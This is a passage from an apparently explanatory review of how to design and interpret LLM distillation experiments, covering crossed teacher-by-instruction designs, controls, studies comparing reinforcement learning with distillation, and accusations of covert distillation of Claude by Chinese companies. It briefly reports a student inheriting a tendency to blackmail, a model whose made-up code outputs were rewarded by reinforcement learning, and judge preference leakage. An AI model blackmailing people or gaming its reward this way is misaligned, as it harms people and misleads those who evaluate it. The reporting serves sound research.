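| Synthetic instructions | 10 | 22 | 16 |
| Average | 11 | 24 | 17.5 |

Suppose a paper introducing synthetic instructions pairs them with responses from the newer generator, and compares the resulting student with one trained on an existing dataset of human-written instructions and responses from the older generator. The first student scores 22 and the second 12, even though the synthetic instructions do worse than the human-written ones with both generators, by 2 points with one and 4 with the other. The 10-point difference combines an average gain of 13 points from the newer generator with an average loss of 3 from the synthetic instructions. Repeating these two runs would measure the combined effect more precisely but wouldn't separate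 its two parts.

The interaction is small here, changing the loss only from 2 points to 4, but some claims depend entirely on it. One is Yin and colleagues' argument that PiKa's difficult instructions need a strong generator. Testing it requires all four cells, because estimating the fourth from the other three assumes that the interaction is zero. The main Magpie comparison also lacks the cell in which Magpie's own teacher answers WildChat's instructions.

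Interactions are also harder to measure. If scores have a standard deviation of σ across training runs and each cell has n runs, the difference between the two row averages has a standard error of σ/√n. The interaction, measured as the difference between the two generators' results (4 − 2 in the example), has a standard error of 2σ/√n. With a standard deviation of one point and three runs per cell, these standard errors are about 0.6 and 1.2 points. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many runs.

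### The other controls

Crossing instructions with generators leaves several other explanations open. The table lists controls for them.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Plain distillation from the same teacher | Any data from this teacher would have helped as much |
| The teacher's own score | The student only moved towards a better model |
| Equal training tokens | The student trained on more text |
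| Several students and random seeds | The result is luck, or holds for one pairing of teacher and student |
| A judge unrelated to any teacher | The judge prefers familiar writing |
| Tests with checkable answers | The student improved only in style |
| A search for paraphrased test questions | The teacher passed on test answers |
| The name of every model used | Another teacher contributed unnoticed |

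Plain distillation often accounts for most of a gain. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) proposes a method that builds a teacher's preferences into reinforcement learning. Its baselines include on-policy distillation (OPD), in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them. The teacher is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning, and the scores are averages over maths benchmarks.

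| Student | Starting score | OPD | Full method | Share of the gain that OPD also achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.33 | 55.97 | 58.96 | 76% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.86 | 44.81 | 46.50 | 75% |
| DSQW-1.5B | 31.70 | 35.27 | 40.00 | 43% |

Without the OPD column, a reader might attribute the full 12.6-point gain on the first student to the new method, which adds only 3.0 points to the gain from the teacher. The method's share of the gain also varies between students, which is a reason to test several.

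Comparing a student's score with its teacher's is most useful when the student scores lower, because imitation could then explain the whole result. A student that outscores its teacher must have gained something from another source, but that source may not be the method under test. For example, the Magpie students that outscored their teachers after DPO had also learned from a reward model's preference labels.

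Counting examples can hide differences in the amount of text. PiKa has a tenth as many pairs as filtered Magpie-Pro, but its responses are longer, so it has up to about a quarter as many tokens. A smaller dataset can match a larger one in training tokens only if the student trains on it for more passes, so no single way of equalising training is right for every question. It is best to report results both for an equal number of passes and for an equal amount of computation.

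### Three cells of a crossed design

Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, come close to a full crossing of method and teacher. Their method trains the teacher to write instructions that suit a particular student. They start with about 10,000 generated pairs, train the student for one step on each pair separately, and compute

influence = loss on reference data before the step − loss after it

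A positive value means the pair helped. They then used DPO to make the teacher more likely to write instructions like the helpful ones. As baselines, they ran ordinary Self-Instruct with the same teacher and with GPT-4o. Each method produced 10,000 pairs for a Llama 3 8B student. The LC win rates below are against the first student in the table, which scores 50 by definition.

| Method | Teacher | LC win rate | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
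|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.00 | 6.49 | 58.76 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-4o | 54.95 | 5.92 | 50.42 |
| Montessori-Instruct, first round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.92 | 6.90 | 58.76 |
| Montessori-Instruct, second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.82 | 7.09 | 60.05 |

With Llama as the teacher throughout, the first round of tailoring gained 4.9 points, almost exactly as much as switching the teacher to GPT-4o without tailoring. On the LC win rate, only the second round beat GPT-4o's data, although the researchers emphasise that their method does so. The second round's student seems to have continued from the first round's, and so had more training.

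The comparison does not include a tailored GPT-4o. Outsiders cannot freely retrain that model, but tailoring a larger open-weight Llama instead could have shown whether tailoring still helps a strong teacher.

The reference data also introduce a second teacher, GPT-4, which wrote the answers to Alpaca's instructions. The tailored Llama model therefore learns to write instructions that help the student predict GPT-4's answers. Because GPT-4 Turbo is the judge in both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, some of the gain could be preference leakage. On GSM8K, which has no judge, the first round brought no improvement and the second added 1.3 points.

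### A teacher with no outside instruction data

Magpie's teachers had been trained on Meta's private instruction data. In *Rethinking Data Synthesis*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) avoided this by fine-tuning the pre-trained Llama 3 8B themselves on 15,000 examples from Tulu V2. They then prompted the model with only "User: ", and it wrote both an instruction and a response, as in Magpie, producing about 25,000 complete pairs. They added these pairs to the original examples, trained a Phi model with about 3 billion parameters on the mixture, and compared it with a model trained on the original examples alone.

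The main question was whether the teacher should learn to predict instructions as well as responses during its own fine-tuning. The study therefore compared a teacher trained with a masked loss, which covers only the responses, with one trained without masking. It also tested each teacher's data with and without simple filters that remove repetitive text and code, which makes a two-by-two design. Each score is an average over six tests, none of which uses a judge.

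| Teacher's training | Unfiltered data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on responses only | 45.38 | 45.15 |
| Loss on instructions and responses | 45.67 | 47.21 |

Chen and colleagues' results suggest an interaction between training on the instructions and filtering the data, although they stress the importance of the former. Removing the mask gained only 0.3 points without the filters but 2.1 points with them, and the filters had no effect on the score for the masked teacher's data. Each score averages two runs, so the exact size of the interaction is uncertain.

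A student trained on the original examples for four passes scored 45.63. The mixture contains about twice as much data, so the researchers also trained a student on the original examples for eight passes, using about as much computation as training on the mixture. It scored 45.75. More training on the same examples therefore does not explain the mixture-trained student's score of 47.21.

Starting from a pre-trained teacher removes one company's instruction data from the comparison, but what the teacher learned in pre-training might still explain some of the gains. One of the largest gains over the eight-pass baseline was on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, where the score rose from 5.46 to 8.50. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model may have learned facts that the smaller Phi model did not, and may pass some of them on in its answers. Having the same teacher answer the original Tulu instructions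 would show how much of the gain comes from Llama's answers and how much from the new instructions.

### Separating chat skill from reasoning

A base model can fail a reasoning test because it cannot reason or because it has not learned to answer requests. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore used instruct models as the baseline in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, a study of reasoning distillation. They trained no models themselves, but compared six published students of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with instruct models of the same family and size. The students have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

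The main measure was whether a model reasons at greater length on problems that take people longer. Across tasks such as arithmetic and syllogisms, the average correlation between reasoning length and human response times was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the instruct models and 0.34 for the students. But the students were more accurate than the instruct models, at 90.0% versus 85.7%.

Hu and colleagues conclude that distillation made the students worse than before. Their comparison with instruct models cannot establish that, because DeepSeek built five of the six students from base models and only the largest from an instruct model. Most of the pairs are therefore two models that shared pre-training but were trained differently afterward, rather than one model before and after distillation. The comparison can still show how distilled reasoning models differ from ordinary chat models of the same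 size, but even that is limited because the researchers counted only the marked reasoning section for the students and the whole answer for the instruct models.

They also conclude that human-like effort comes from reinforcement learning and does not carry over to models trained by imitation. But R1, the model trained with reinforcement learning, is about ten times as large as the largest student. A fair test would apply both kinds of training to the same base model.

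### Reinforcement learning and distillation on the same base models

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, ran that comparison on eight base models, but measured maths accuracy rather than reasoning length. The teacher for seven of the models was a 14B Qwen2.5 model trained with reinforcement learning. The smallest model's teacher was a 1.5B model trained the same way. The table shows average accuracy on three maths benchmarks. The researchers combined the two methods only for models with up to 3 billion parameters because of the cost.

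| Base model | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
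| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation on seven of the eight models, and the combination was best wherever the researchers tried it. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tends to write Python code and then make up the code's output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency because answers produced this way were often correct. Distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no code.

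For each base model, the comparison uses the same questions, prompts and tests for both methods, but not the same amount of computation. Distillation made a single pass over one solution per question, while reinforcement learning had the model attempt each question many times. Reinforcement learning also learned from the correct final answers, whereas distillation learned from the teacher's text, apparently including its wrong solutions. A student given several checked solutions per question might have closed some of the smaller gaps.

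The choice of teacher may matter too. The largest gap, 28 points, is for Llama-3.1-8B, which learned from a Qwen teacher. Students often learn less from unfamiliar text, and the researchers did not try a Llama teacher, so the result compares reinforcement learning with distillation from one teacher only. The same table gives the teacher's score in one case, and there the teacher's ability was not the limit, since the 0.5B student scored 35.8 after distillation and its teacher scored 64.6.

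The ranking also depends on the measure. Reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but distillation did better on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, when k was large. Javaheri and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. The distillation loss grows without limit as the student's probability for a solution the teacher wrote approaches zero, so the student spreads its probability over all the teacher's approaches and gives some to faulty mixtures of them. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, so the student can settle on one reliable approach. Distillation thus makes more problems solvable at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then train the student to solve them often.

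Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about which method is better. Much of the disagreement could come from differences in the teacher, the base model and the number of attempts, none of which is part of either method.

### Better behaviour: the method or the teacher

The same problem arises when researchers train a model to behave better. Suppose a laboratory collects ethical dilemmas, has its best-behaved model answer them, and finds that a student trained on the answers misbehaves less. The student may have learned from the dilemmas, or it may have picked up its teacher's general character, which it might have done just as well from the teacher's answers about cooking. A crossed design separates the effect of the dilemmas from the effect of the teacher.

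| | Responses by the student's own starting model | Responses by the better-behaved model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Effect of further training alone | Adds the effect of copying the teacher |
| Dilemmas | Adds the effect of the dilemmas | Adds both, and any interaction |

The cell that combines ordinary prompts with the better-behaved teacher is the easiest to leave out, but Conmy's experiments on inherited traits suggest it matters. If a tendency to blackmail can spread to some student models through unrelated answers, good behaviour probably can too.

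Conmy's test on Chinese politics also shows that the effect of a set of prompts can depend completely on which model answers them. Adding the same questions about China made the student deny more documented facts when a Qwen model answered them and far fewer when a Gemma model did, so any claim about whether such questions make a model more honest has to specify the teacher.

Claims that distilled models are unsafe need similar controls. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* said that models built by copying Claude without permission were unlikely to keep its safeguards. By September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* stated flatly that they do not transfer. This must be true of safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, because a student never trains on them. It is less obvious for refusals the model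 itself has learned. The Magpie-Pro student, for example, still refused most jailbreak prompts.

Anthropic also reports that a distilled model in its own research could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects, but it gives no figures. A convincing test would be to train one copy of a base model on Claude's answers and a second copy on another teacher's answers to the same prompts, then measure each copy's refusals and dangerous abilities. This would show whether the danger comes from Claude in particular or from making any base model better at following instructions.

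### Released models with undisclosed teachers

All these controls assume that researchers know which models produced the training data, but for many released models, outsiders don't know. Some developers name a teacher. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. In other cases, outsiders have only accusations. Early in 2025, DeepSeek faced claims that it had trained R1 on the outputs of American models, and it disputed them.

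According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that they had been targets of what they call distillation attacks, and Google described one with 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic objects to covert, unauthorised distillation, but describes the method as legitimate and says developers routinely use it on their own models.

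In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a White House memo that made the same charge. In a September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
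| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ, so the totals can't be used to rank the companies. If Moonshot's exchanges were spread over the full three months, DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic gives no counts for the other two companies. It says SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers and MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company.

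An exchange with a teacher model also doesn't always produce a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and that several companies had Claude grade answers or write tasks. A teacher can therefore influence a student without writing any of the responses the student is trained on, and a developer who named only the model that generated those responses would leave out much of the teacher's influence.

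In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names six companies and concludes from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of their development strategy. Scale cannot establish that. It would take a comparison between models trained with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies could run.

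Some details of the advisory are also doubtful. It says the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both of which came out months after R1's release in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The advisory also states that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. A White House official made the same accusation in July, and Forkast described it as unproven. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's activity mentions Opus models but not Fable. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 on 16 July, so Fable's outputs could have affected only the last weeks of K3's training.

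The Chinese government first replied directly to the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, which concerned Kimi K3. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. After the September advisory, it called the charges groundless and a double standard, according to Chen and Li's (2026) report for the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The argument that distillation is normal addresses the charge that the technique is wrong, but not Anthropic's specific claims about fraudulent accounts.

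The companies themselves have said less. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Alibaba did not respond to the same newspaper's request for comment, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted an expert who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. The expert used to lead a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

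### Tracing a student to its teacher

Anthropic identified the companies by matching network addresses, payment methods and other account data. In some cases it traced accounts to individual researchers or matched the timing of requests to a company's product plans. This kind of evidence can show who sent the requests, but not which answers went into training or how much they helped. Anthropic describes its attributions as high-confidence but publishes no error rate, and outsiders cannot check them without the account records.

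The other approach is to look for the teacher's style in the student's answers. The text classifier in the preference leakage study misidentified the teacher 17.6% of the time, compared with two thirds of the time for random guessing among the three teachers.

That test was much easier than a real case. Each student had one teacher, and the classifier only had to choose among three known candidates. Such a classifier would assign a student of a fourth model to one of those three. Released models learn from many sources, and many then go through reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues also note that methods relying on subtle patterns in text often fail once someone rephrases it.

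Even a fairly accurate test for a model's teacher is unreliable when few models had that teacher. Suppose a test correctly flags 90% of the models trained on a certain teacher's outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 10 models in 100 had that teacher, the test would flag, on average, nine of them and 4.5 of the other 90, so a third of the flagged models would be false positives.

Even a correct match would not prove a covert campaign. A model can acquire ChatGPT's style from WildChat, from web pages that quote ChatGPT, or from another model trained on ChatGPT's answers. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, and if Kimi K2.5 was trained on Claude's outputs, Inkling may have inherited something from Claude even though its developer used only Kimi.

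### Comparing laboratories

An undisclosed teacher confounds comparisons between laboratories more than experiments within one laboratory. If a developer trains two versions of a model on data from the same teacher and changes only the training method, the difference in their scores is still informative about the method. When two laboratories' models differ by a few points, the cause may be the method, the amount of computation or a teacher that neither report mentions. The same problem applies to American companies' small models, because the companies distil them from larger models that they may not describe.

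Ignoring the teacher's contribution distorts cost comparisons most. The US advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of data obtained from other companies' models. That value is unknown, but the same objection applies to Magpie, whose low cost per example excludes what Meta spent on aligning the teacher.

Efforts to stop distillation create another confound. The advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, and Anthropic has said it is developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation. A researcher who collects a large dataset from a closed model may therefore receive worse answers than ordinary users and wrongly conclude that the model is a poor teacher.

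Evaluators may not even know which model they are testing. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. It says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and that DeepSeek selected requests from users of coding tools such as Claude Code. If this is true, anyone who benchmarked these companies' hosted services while this was happening, particularly on coding, may have measured Claude, and anyone who built a dataset from the services' outputs may have unknowingly used Claude as the teacher. When a developer publishes its model's weights, evaluators can avoid this problem by running the model on their own machines.
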